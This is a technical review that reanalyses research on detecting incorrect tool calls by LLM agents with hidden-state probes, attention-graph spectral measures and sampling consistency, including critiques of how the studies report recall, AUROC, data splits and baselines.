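Healy and colleagues compare the probe with two measures of sampling consistency. For both, they prompt the agent three times with the same request. One measure, which they call "non-contradiction probability", checks whether the function names and arguments agree, and the other computes the cosine similarity between the calls. For the first, they cite *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), but the method in that paper is much more elaborate. It expands a statement into a tree of logically related claims and evaluates them jointly.

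The two sampling measures gave almost the same results, with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 on all three models. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is less accurate but conclude that it has higher recall on every model.

That conclusion comes from a mismatch in their main table. The figures for sampling are the precision and recall for wrong calls, while those for the probe are averages over correct and wrong calls, weighted by how many there are of each. Recall averaged in this way always equals accuracy. On GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, the probe handles 97% of the correct calls and 53% of the wrong ones properly, which averages to 86%. The like-for-like figures, using the agreement measure, are:

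| Model | Recall, probe | Recall, sampling | Precision, probe | Precision, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The probe finds more of the wrong calls only on Qwen-7B, and there it raises far more false alarms.

The calculation below converts these figures into ETCU, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong call at medium risk and 9 at high risk. It assumes the same mix of correct and wrong calls for both methods, taken from the probe's results.

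| Model and risk | Run every call | Probe | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medium | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-7B, medium | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | −1.43 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high | −3.30 | −1.04 | −0.46 |
| Qwen-7B, high | −0.67 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At medium risk, the probe helps on two models and hurts on Qwen-7B, where running every call would score better. At high risk, the probe does worse on two models than running no calls at all. Some of this is due to the threshold, which Healy and colleagues didn't choose for either level of risk. A stricter threshold would improve the high-risk scores, since holding back every call always scores 0.

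The sampling results have problems of their own. When precision is perfect, the only mistakes are wrong calls that the method missed, so:

1 − accuracy = (1 − recall) × share of calls that are wrong

For Llama-3.1-8B, the other method's accuracy of 0.935 and recall of 0.733 imply that 24% of the calls were wrong, compared with 43% in the probe's results. The shares are 11% and 17% for Qwen-7B, and they match for GPT-OSS-20B. The two methods therefore seem to have been tested on different calls or with different labels for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B.

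Precision of 1.00 is also suspiciously high. A model that generates calls with some randomness should occasionally vary a correct one, and each such case would be a false alarm. The program may have compared the samples with the reference call instead of with each other, which would have given the baselines access to the correct answers. The description of the method is too brief to rule this out. In the later test by Noël and colleagues, agreement among five samples performed close to chance on most models.

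The January results therefore don't show which method is more accurate. They also don't include raw confidence, perplexity or token entropy, which take very little computation. Without these, we can't tell whether the probe provides any information that isn't already in the token probabilities.

### The case for a single pass

The main argument for the probe is that it adds little computation. It uses hidden states that the model computes anyway while writing the call. With 12,288 inputs, the probe's network needs about 6 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B to generate one token. An agent could run this check on every call, including harmless lookups that wouldn't justify generating three more answers.

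Healy and colleagues put the overhead of the sampling methods at five times, although they generate only three samples. They don't report how long the probe takes. Su and colleagues timed a similar classifier, which took 0.05 seconds for a response that took 1.52 seconds to generate, or about 3% extra. The methods they tested that compare several sampled answers took 15 to 27 seconds. Tool calls are shorter and easier to compare than passages of text, so the gap between sampling and a probe would be smaller, but sampling would still take several times as much computation as writing the call once.

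The last layer is also convenient because software like vLLM doesn't always give access to the others. A developer could combine the two methods by generating extra samples only for calls that the probe flags. This would remove many false alarms with little extra computation, but it wouldn't catch the 38% to 47% of wrong calls that the probe misses.

### Ten ways to pool hidden states

Healy and colleagues also tested ten ways of turning the last layer's hidden states into features. They used Qwen-7B and the shopping agent data, with 70% of the calls for training and 30% for testing. Some methods take the mean, maximum or minimum over all tokens, some use a single token, and others join up to five vectors.

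The choice of method made almost no difference. Mean pooling had the highest accuracy, at 0.746, and minimum pooling the lowest, at 0.739. AUROC ranged from 0.716 to 0.721. Even with 600 test calls, the margin of error for each accuracy would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the ranking is probably mostly due to chance. Healy and colleagues conclude that methods using the whole sequence consistently beat single tokens, but the last token alone had an accuracy of 0.744, higher than five methods that use the whole sequence.

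One of the ten methods uses the "CLS token", a special token that some older models place at the start of a text for classification. Models like Qwen-7B don't have one, and Healy and colleagues don't explain what they used instead. If it was the first token of the call, the probe did about as well before the model wrote any arguments as it did afterwards. It would then be detecting mainly how difficult the request is, not whether the arguments are right.

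The vector built from the name, arguments and closing token isn't among the ten, and it may not have been used in the main experiments either. Healy and colleagues list input sizes of 3,584, 2,880 and 4,096 for their networks. These match a single hidden state, while three joined together would need inputs three times as large. They mention an optional step that could compress z to this size, but by default it does nothing. The main results could therefore come from plain mean pooling.

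On a poster about the work, Healy and colleagues suggest that the limit on performance is inherent to the model's representations. Comparing the ten methods can't show this, because they all read the same layer, and Yeats and colleagues found that middle to late layers work better than the last one. Flawed labels could also limit every method equally. Su and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with Llama-2-13B on Wikipedia text. Changing which tokens they used from the last layer only moved accuracy between 0.70 and 0.72, while averaging over all tokens in the first layer instead of the last lowered it from 0.70 to 0.65.

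## Attention patterns compared with hidden states in seven models

Three of the January paper's four authors later tested their probe against detectors that use attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their new co-author, Valentin Noël of the consulting firm Devoteam, had developed this approach. Noël and colleagues presented the comparison at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They found that both kinds of detector rank wrong calls well and recommended choosing between them by model size, though their own results give little support to that recommendation.

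### Attention as a graph

In each layer, the model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from that token and the ones before it. The attention weights set the proportions, so they add up to 1 for each token. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

Take a text of three tokens, where the third is an argument value in a tool call:

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
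|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned such weights into a graph that links every pair of tokens. A link's strength is the average of the attention in the two directions, one of which is always 0 because a token can't attend to later ones. Here, the strengths are 0.3 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.2 between 2 and 3. If a layer has several heads, the graph uses their average.

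The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with each token's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative of each link's strength elsewhere:

```
 0.5  -0.3  -0.2
-0.3   0.5  -0.2
-0.2  -0.2   0.4
```

The eigenvectors of this matrix are lists of numbers that are only rescaled when the matrix multiplies them, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The matrix turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 0, as it is for every graph of this kind. It turns (1, 1, −2) into (0.6, 0.6, −1.2), so another is 0.6, and it turns (1, −1, 0) into (0.8, −0.8, 0), so the third is 0.8. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.6.

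The Fiedler value measures how well connected the graph is. If token 3 put only 0.04 of its attention on each of the other two tokens and 0.92 on itself, its links to them would each have a strength of 0.02, and the Fiedler value would fall to 0.06. The value would be 0 if token 3 had no links. Noël and colleagues associate wrong calls with fragmented attention like this. In the example, the model would be writing the argument value while barely using the rest of the text.

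However, the Fiedler value doesn't show which token is isolated. It would also be 0.06 if token 2 were the one with weak links, even if token 2 were only a comma. It also ignores the direction of the links. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proved that no measure of this type can distinguish an attention matrix from the same matrix with every link reversed.

A more practical problem is that an attention detector could score well partly by measuring length, because a tool call with more arguments is longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Noël and colleagues don't report how well length alone would do. Dahlem and colleagues studied false statements in ordinary text and found a correlation of 0.78 between the Fiedler value and text length in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Controlling for length lowered the AUROC of some detectors by up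 to 0.28. Attention measures lost the most, hidden-state features lost about 0.09, and token entropy lost almost nothing.

### Earlier tests of attention graphs

Errors can come with either a higher or a lower Fiedler value. In the 2025 study, false statements raised GPT-2's average from 0.77 to 0.81 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.80 to 0.20. Dahlem and colleagues found that a related measure was linked to errors in opposite directions on two datasets. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to know which values should count as a warning.

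The best evidence for the idea comes from mathematics. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) reported that valid proofs had higher Fiedler values than invalid ones in seven models. Proof length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in the model where Noël checked, a related attention measure was 91% to 98% accurate for proofs of every length.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, February 2026) applied the method to tool calls from the Glaive dataset. In the main result, a single measure at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of 217 wrong calls (98.2%). But its precision was only 23.6%, which means it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging all of them would have caught every error with a precision of 21.7%. The measure's AUROC was 0.541, barely better than guessing.

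Combinations of measures did better. On financial requests, where Llama-3.1-8B got 61% of its calls wrong, three measures together caught 86% of the errors, and 81% of the calls they flagged were wrong. Out of 1,000 calls, an agent that held back the flagged ones would run about 263 correct calls and 85 wrong ones. Its ETCU would be 0.18 at medium risk, compared with −0.23 for running everything. At high risk it would be −0.50, so the agent should run nothing.

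Noël describes the method as training-free, but it needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the thresholds, and someone has to choose the measures and layers. Four measures at each of 32 layers give 128 candidates, and there are about 265 million ways to pick five of them. The reported counts cover all 1,000 calls, so Noël seems to have picked the five using at least some of the same calls, which would make the scores too high.

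The February study also compares attention measures with perplexity. For Mistral 7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 and the best single attention measure had 0.80, while a combination of five reached 0.90. For the small Qwen model, perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.28, so wrong calls usually had lower perplexity than correct ones. These baselines may contain a mistake, though. Perplexity and mean log-probability rank calls in exactly opposite orders, so their AUROCs should match or add up to 1, but for Llama-3.1-8B on general requests they are 0.71 and 0.54.

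### SpRich and LMM

For the seven-model comparison, Noël and colleagues calculated five measures from each layer's graph: the Fiedler value, the sum of the eigenvalues, how evenly that sum is spread across the eigenvalues, the share of it that comes from the larger half of them, and how much a signal differs between strongly linked tokens. They then built two kinds of detector.

SpRich summarizes how each measure changes from layer to layer, using 15 statistics such as the mean, slope and range. A logistic regression turns these into a score. (Five measures with 15 statistics each would make 75 features, but Noël and colleagues give a figure of 135 to 200.)

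LMM, short for "layerwise multi-metric", uses every layer's values directly. Suppose one call has Fiedler values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 in four layers, and another has 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean, minimum and range are identical, but LMM can distinguish them by whether the dip is in layer 2 or layer 3. It uses boosted trees, a series of 200 small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the trees overfitted, so LMM used logistic regression instead.

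The third detector is the January paper's hidden-state probe, which uses the vectors for the function name, arguments and closing token. Here the vectors come from eight evenly spaced layers instead of only the last.

All three can run after the model has written a call once, but attention weights take up far more memory than hidden states. For 1,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B has a million attention weights in each of the 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, about a billion in total. The hidden-state probe uses only 98,304 numbers. Calculating the exact Fiedler values took 3.3 seconds per call, but Noël and colleagues reduced this to 19 milliseconds by using a smaller, approximate graph.

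### The data and the main results

The models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, Noël and colleagues took 750 to 1,000 examples from Glaive and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A program labelled each call by comparing it with the reference call, ignoring capitalization and tiny numerical differences. It marked unparseable output as wrong.

The split between training and test sets only keeps examples together if their reference calls are identical. A request for five days of weather in Sydney and one for three days in Perth have different reference calls, so one could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The split was meant to prevent this by keeping each prompt template in one set. Because it doesn't, the results apply to tools the detectors were trained on.

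These are the AUROCs on the test sets, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Hidden-state probe | LMM | SpRich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | **0.922** (0.873–0.963) | 0.918 (0.857–0.971) | 0.856 (0.784–0.919) |
| Gemma-4-2B | **0.967** (0.935–0.990) | 0.918 (0.858–0.969) | 0.894 (0.827–0.950) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 (0.908–0.980) | **0.957** (0.922–0.985) | 0.896 (0.833–0.944) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | **0.948** (0.909–0.982) | 0.933 (0.885–0.974) | 0.905 (0.854–0.955) |
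| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | **0.969** (0.934–0.999) | 0.924 (0.865–0.972) | 0.432 (0.327–0.543) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 (0.778–0.911) | 0.870 (0.811–0.922) | **0.888** (0.831–0.935) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 (0.824–0.933) | **0.917** (0.873–0.959) | 0.907 (0.853–0.953) |

The hidden-state probe does much better here than in January, when Healy and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.72 on Qwen-7B with every method they used to pool the last layer. The extra layers may explain the improvement, although the models and labels also changed.

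LMM also beat three other published detectors on the four models where Noël and colleagues compared them. One of these, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), trains a classifier on the largest Laplacian eigenvalues of the model's attention maps. It scored between 0.62 and 0.90, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 for LMM.

Noël and colleagues do not report calibration error for any detector, so the scores may need correcting before an agent can use them with the payoff rule.

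### Choosing a detector by model size

Noël and colleagues recommend LMM for models with up to 3 billion parameters and those with 14 billion or more, and SpRich for models with 8 billion. But the hidden-state probe had the highest score in four of the seven models, including three of the four with up to 3 billion parameters. Its average score was 0.926, compared with 0.920 for LMM.

The test sets are also too small to separate the detectors. Each has only about 110 to 150 calls, which would include 22 to 30 errors if a fifth were wrong, as in the February study. Apart from SpRich's failure on Phi-4 Mini, the intervals of all three detectors overlap in every model. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. A direct test of the differences would be more sensitive because the detectors scored the same calls, but Noël and colleagues don't report one.

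The paper attributes the result at 8 billion parameters to a signal that is weak in each layer and spread across many. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 32 layers had somewhat informative Fiedler values, but the average AUROC of a single layer was only 0.59. LMM overfitted, scoring 1.000 on the training calls and 0.870 on the test calls. SpRich pools the layers, which should help when the signal is spread out this way. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for a lead of only 0.018 in a single model.

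Noël and colleagues also ran a second experiment with three sizes of Llama, to separate the effect of size from that of model family. They used about 437 examples per model and gave every detector only eight layers:

| Model | Hidden-state probe | LMM | SpRich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

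The attention detectors improved with model size, but the hidden-state probe was best every time. SpRich came last at 8 billion parameters, the size for which it was recommended. Size wasn't the only difference between the models, because Noël and colleagues compressed the largest model's weights to four bits to fit it into memory.

The probe's score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.848 in the main experiment to 0.916 in this one. Noël and colleagues attribute the change to random variation in the smaller sample. If random variation can change a score by 0.07, it could also explain every gap between the top two detectors in the main table, the largest of which is 0.049.

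LMM's score for the 1B model fell from 0.918 to 0.570, even though LMM still had half of the model's 16 layers. Noël and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing layers, but the smaller training set may have contributed. The hidden-state probe's score fell by only 0.036, so the probe seems safer for a developer with few labelled calls.

### The collapse on Phi-4 Mini

SpRich scored 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini, which is no better than guessing. Noël and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention. An attention head calculates its weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys, which saves memory. Phi-4 Mini has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys. Noël and colleagues say that heads with the same keys produce identical rows of weights, which leaves the Laplacian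 with too little information.

But each head still has its own queries. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out a scaling factor, a head with the query (2, 0) gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while a head with the query (0, 2) gives them 0.12 and 0.88.

Noël and colleagues mention that the Llama models also use grouped-query attention with 8 sets of keys. SpRich scored between 0.856 and 0.896 on these models in the main test. Dahlem and colleagues also found usable attention signals in Llama-3.1-8B.

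LMM's result is further evidence against the explanation. LMM uses the same five measures for each layer and reached 0.924 on Phi-4 Mini, so the measures must have been informative. Something probably went wrong when SpRich summarized them, perhaps a numerical error. A developer can therefore find out whether SpRich will work by testing it on labelled calls, but probably not by checking the model's attention design.

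### Combining the two signals

If attention and hidden states reveal different errors, combining them should help. Noël and colleagues tried a weighted average:

combined score = α · attention score + (1 − α) · hidden-state score

They chose α on the validation set from 41 values between 0 and 1. For the five smaller models, the best α was 0.10 or less, so the combination was nearly the same as the hidden-state probe alone. The combination beat the best single detector only on Llama-3.2-1B, by 0.004. It was 0.020 worse on Llama-3.1-8B.

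Noël and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on both sets of features together, again without a clear gain. A gain was hard to achieve in this test because they trained these combined detectors on the validation set, which has no more than 150 calls, while the hidden states supply about 100,000 features and attention a few hundred at most.

Noël and colleagues conclude that the two signals detect mostly the same errors, but they also report that LMM alone caught 14% to 31% of the wrong calls in the tests, while the hidden-state probe alone caught at most 7%. That would suggest that the signals differ, unless LMM flagged more calls overall. The paper doesn't give the false alarm rates that would settle this.

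### Token probabilities and five samples

Noël and colleagues say that token probabilities and agreement among five samples reach AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 "across seven models". Their table covers five models, and some of its values are higher:

| Model | Best single attention measure | Token probabilities | Agreement of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.773 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
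| Gemma-4-2B | 0.874 | 0.672 | 0.820 (reversed) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.767 | 0.615 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.818 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.850 | 0.655 (reversed) | 0.500 |

"Reversed" means that high confidence went with wrong calls. For Phi-4, calls with higher token probabilities were more often wrong, and the usual scoring gives 0.346. For Gemma, calls were more often wrong when the samples agreed more. The usual scoring gives 0.180, so an agent that trusted agreement would do much worse than one that guessed.

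Noël and colleagues take this to mean that the models make wrong calls with high confidence. The labels could also explain the result. If Gemma often writes a call in a format that the program can't parse, it may do so in all five samples, and the program would then mark a unanimous answer as wrong. A schema check would catch such errors without any estimator.

The comparison favours attention because Noël and colleagues picked the best attention measure for each model from dozens of combinations of measure and layer, but made no such selection for the output-based scores. LMM, SpRich and the hidden-state probe also learned from hundreds of labelled calls. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the token probabilities and entropies of the same calls.

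Noël and colleagues tested a version for developers without labels, which compares each layer's Fiedler value with a threshold and takes a majority vote. It reached 0.72 to 0.81. They set the thresholds using a substitute for a statistic that normally requires labels, but don't explain the substitute.

### Conflicting results for sampling

In January, Healy and colleagues found that agreement among three samples caught 45% to 79% of wrong calls with almost no false alarms. For a yes-or-no score like theirs, AUROC is:

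AUROC = (1 + share of wrong calls flagged − share of correct calls flagged) / 2

This gives about 0.90 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 for Qwen-7B. In the workshop paper, agreement among five samples scored between 0.500 and 0.512 on four of the five models. The two papers share three authors and a dataset, but the later paper doesn't discuss the difference.

One possible reason is that the five answers were sampled with little or no randomness, which would make them nearly always the same. Almost every call would then get the same score whether or not it was correct, and AUROC would be close to 0.5. The 0.500 for Phi-4 is consistent with this. Noël and colleagues generated the main calls with randomness switched off, but they don't say what setting they used for the five samples.

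The January result could also be too good, because its near-perfect precision may come from a comparison with the reference calls.

The models differ as well. Llama-3.1-8B is in both papers, but the later one gives no sampling result for it, so the papers' sampling results can't be compared on the same model. The January calls came from agents for calculations, finance, health and similar tasks. Given a calculation, a model may sometimes call the calculator and sometimes work out the answer itself, which would make its samples disagree more often than on other requests.

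To resolve the conflict, someone would need to run both procedures on the same calls and report how often the samples differ. Until then, neither paper is good evidence about how sampling compares with a probe.

### Harder calls

Noël and colleagues also tested 500 harder requests from the Berkeley benchmark, which involve several tools or several calls at once:

| Model | Hidden-state probe | LMM | Combination |
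|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.898 (0.750–1.000) | 0.894 (0.764–0.986) | 0.898 (0.759–1.000) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.800 (0.626–0.945) | 0.742 (0.565–0.896) | 0.838 (0.693–0.952) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.679 (0.538–0.828) | 0.842 (0.719–0.942) | 0.842 (0.716–0.944) |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden-state probe fell by 0.169, from 0.848 on Glaive to 0.679, while the attention-based LMM lost only 0.028. On Qwen-2.5-3B, LMM fell by 0.191 and the probe by 0.148. The Llama result is the best for attention in the paper and suggests that attention may be more reliable when requests change, but the Qwen result points the other way. Combining the signals improved the result on Qwen by 0.038, although Noël and colleagues write that merging "never helps".

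Noël and colleagues present this as a test of detectors trained only on single calls, but the wide intervals raise some doubt about that. If the detectors had been trained on Glaive alone, all 500 Berkeley requests would have been available for testing, and the intervals should have been narrower than those for the 110 to 150 Glaive calls, unless very few of the Berkeley calls were wrong. For LMM on Llama-3.2-3B, the interval is more than three times as wide. The researchers may have trained new detectors on part of the Berkeley data and tested them on the rest, in which case the scores wouldn't measure transfer.

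## Linear probes in 18 models, tested on unseen kinds of error

A probe may recognize wrong calls in general, or only the mistakes in its training data. Yeats and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, investigated this in August 2026. They ran 18 models on the same requests, extended the January paper's last-layer probe to other layers, and tested probes on kinds of error missing from the training data. The probes ranked wrong calls well, especially in the largest models. It's less certain that they recognize wrong calls in general, because most of the errors came from requests in two programming languages.

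### The Berkeley benchmark

The requests come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It covers single calls, several calls at once and tasks with many steps, in several programming languages. Experts chose some of the functions and users contributed others. In a sample request from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified version of the benchmark, a user describes a dice game and the model must call `calc_binomial_probability` with the right arguments.

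For single-turn requests, a program checks the call without running it. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, argument names and values, and compares each part with the reference call. The reference can list several acceptable values for an argument. For a weather request, the program might accept both "Sydney" and "Sydney, Australia", but reject `days="5"` because the number is written as text.

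The checker rejects some valid calls. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to 2,351 single-turn Berkeley calls by GPT-5.3-chat, and it rejected about 373. Their more flexible checker accepted 67 of those, or 18%. If the share is similar for other models, nearly one in five calls labeled wrong in a probe's training data may be correct.

Yeats and colleagues used 750 requests per model, each of which needs one call. The table shows how many calls two of the models got wrong:

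| Requests | Number | Wrong calls, Qwen3-8B | Wrong calls, watt-tool-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, one tool offered | 400 | 16 | 10 |
| Python, several tools offered | 200 | 9 | 8 |
| Java, one tool offered | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| JavaScript, one tool offered | 50 | 19 | 13 |

### A probe at every fifth layer

Yeats and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer starting with layer 5. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of these layers in each model, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. They used 70% of the calls for training and the other 30% for testing, with the same share of errors in both sets.

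They left out four models that got about a fifth or more of their calls wrong, because they wanted to study models that call tools reliably. The results therefore provide little evidence about probes in unreliable models, although two side experiments use one of the excluded models, Llama-3.1-8B. Of the remaining 14 models, nine have 7 or 8 billion parameters, one has 14 billion and four have 70 billion.

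Each test set has 225 calls, of which only 20 to 37 are wrong. With so few wrong calls, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 to 0.11, so small differences between individual models could easily be due to chance. Averages over several models are more reliable.

### Better results in larger models

In most models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. The average was about 0.06 higher for the 70B models than for the 8B ones, and it peaked in the middle to late layers. This peak suggests that a probe on the last layer, like the one in the January paper, isn't the best choice. However, for a 32-layer model, the comparison stops at layer 30, so it doesn't include the last layer.

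Yeats and colleagues also report the average precision over all levels of recall (the area under the precision-recall curve), divided by the share of calls that are wrong. Most models scored above 3.5, meaning that flagged calls were on average more than 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as calls picked at random. The 70B models scored about 2 points higher, partly because their lower error rates raise the highest possible score, which is 1 divided by the error rate. That maximum is 11.4 for watt-tool-70B, which got 8.8% of its calls wrong, and 6.1 for a model that got 16.4% wrong.

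Yeats and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the probes work better on larger models simply because those models tend to make fewer mistakes. Among the nine smaller models, accuracy explained only 0.5% of the variation in AUROC. The larger models phi-4 (14B) and CoALM-70B got about 85% of their calls right, much like the 8B models, but their probes scored about 0.08 higher.

Comparing phi-4 and CoALM-70B with the 8B models gives better evidence. The nine smaller models all have accuracies between 83.6% and 88.8%, too narrow a range to reveal much. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not have caused the improvement.

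### What the programming language gives away

Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the requests but account for at least half the errors in each of the 14 models. A probe could score well just by detecting the programming language, which the hidden state surely encodes.

The accuracies that Yeats and colleagues list are enough to calculate how well this shortcut would work. For Qwen3-8B, a program that flagged all Java and JavaScript calls and no others would catch 59 of the 84 errors (70%) and stop 91 of the 666 correct calls (14%). That gives an AUROC of 0.78 without using the model. Across the 14 models, the shortcut's AUROC ranges from 0.68 to 0.79, with an average of 0.72 for the 8B models and 0.74 for the 70B models.

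The probes' AUROC of 0.80 is higher than the shortcut's 0.72, so they must detect something else too. But that margin is much smaller than their margin over guessing, which scores 0.50. The shortcut might also help explain why the probes did well at most layers, since even an early layer should contain the language of the request.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different method on the same benchmark. A score based on hidden states ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors involved tool lists in which at least two tools had example requests in the dataset. Checking only for that condition, without using a model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the hidden-state score reached only 0.51 to 0.63.

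A fair test would train and test the probes on the 600 Python requests alone. With Qwen3-8B, that would leave only 25 errors, about seven of them in the test set, so a fair test would need more data.

### Training on some kinds of error and testing on others

A developer can't collect examples of every mistake an agent will ever make. To see whether probes can detect unfamiliar ones, Yeats and colleagues divided the six kinds of error into two groups, trained a probe on one group and tested it on the other. Half of the correct calls went into training and half into testing. They did this with two different divisions, A/B and C/D. The numbers in brackets are Qwen3-8B's errors:

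| Group | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| A | Wrong value (41), missing argument (1), broken syntax (1) |
| B | Wrong type (31), unnecessary call (7), invented name (3) |
| C | Wrong type (31), missing argument (1), broken syntax (1) |
| D | Wrong value (41), unnecessary call (7), invented name (3) |

Many of the models had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions between A and B. The 70B models did better than the 8B ones by about 0.05 to 0.1, and their middle layers did slightly better than the others. The results for C and D were similar, and larger models did as well as smaller ones or better.

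Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes learn general features of incorrect tool calls, and that larger models represent incorrectness more abstractly. If so, a probe could detect mistakes that nobody anticipated.

The numbers in the table suggest a narrower conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, both divisions mainly test whether a probe trained on wrong values can detect wrong types, and vice versa. Both are mistakes in the arguments of an otherwise sensible call, and other errors are too rare to affect the result much. The mix varies between models, with more syntax errors in phi-4 and more unnecessary calls in Hermes-2-Pro, but most of the 14 models made mainly value and type errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a probe trained on bad arguments would detect a call to an invented function.

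The programming language could also help a probe transfer. Of Qwen3-8B's 84 errors, 59 are in Java or JavaScript. Group B has only 41 errors, so at least 18 of those 59 must be among the 43 errors in group A. Likewise, at least 16 must be in group B. These languages therefore account for at least 39% of the errors in each group, compared with 14% of the correct calls. A probe that learned from group A to flag calls in these languages would also catch many errors in group B. If the share were 70% in both groups, the language alone would give an AUROC of 0.78 whichever group the probe was trained on, which is about as high as the transfer results.

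Research on other tasks gives further reason for caution. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on one dataset usually did better than guessing on others. But measures based on the model's output scores achieved most of that performance, so the probes may have been detecting ordinary uncertainty. The paper concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense questions, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69.

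*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a geometric explanation. A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction. The directions that separate right from wrong answers on different tasks are nearly at right angles, so we can learn almost nothing about a state's position along one from its position along another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found the same. Tool calls resemble each other more than mathematics resembles commonsense questions, so probes may well transfer better between kinds of wrong call. But these results make it unlikely that a single direction marks errors in all of a model's work.

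### Python calls from another dataset

The appendix has stronger evidence that the probes do more than detect Java. Yeats and colleagues ran five of the 8B models on about 35,800 Glaive requests, all for Python functions, and the probes had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98. Their AUROCs were slightly lower, but still in that range, when the only errors were wrong values, most of which a schema check misses.

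These test sets are also far larger. Qwen3-8B got 6.6% of the calls wrong, about 2,400 errors in total, so chance has little effect on the scores. Glaive's many duplicate texts could still inflate the scores unless Yeats and colleagues kept all copies of a text in the same set.

They then trained probes to detect wrong values in one dataset and tested them on the other. The AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75, slightly more than halfway through the layers, and was about 0.10 lower in the first layers. Every Glaive call is in Python, so a probe trained on the Berkeley requests can't use the programming language to find errors there. This makes the cross-dataset result the paper's best evidence for a signal that isn't tied to one dataset.

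However, the probes lost about half of their advantage over guessing when they were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Someone who downloads a probe trained on a public benchmark should expect a similar drop, and would get better results by training one on labelled calls from their own agent.

### Models trained to use tools

Developers often train models further on examples of tool use. Four of the nine smaller models had this training, and the other five had only general training to follow instructions. Probes worked better on the five general models by about 0.05 in AUROC, but this is a small difference between two small groups of models that also differ in other ways.

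Yeats and colleagues tried to control for those differences by comparing two models built from the same base model. Probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on tool use.

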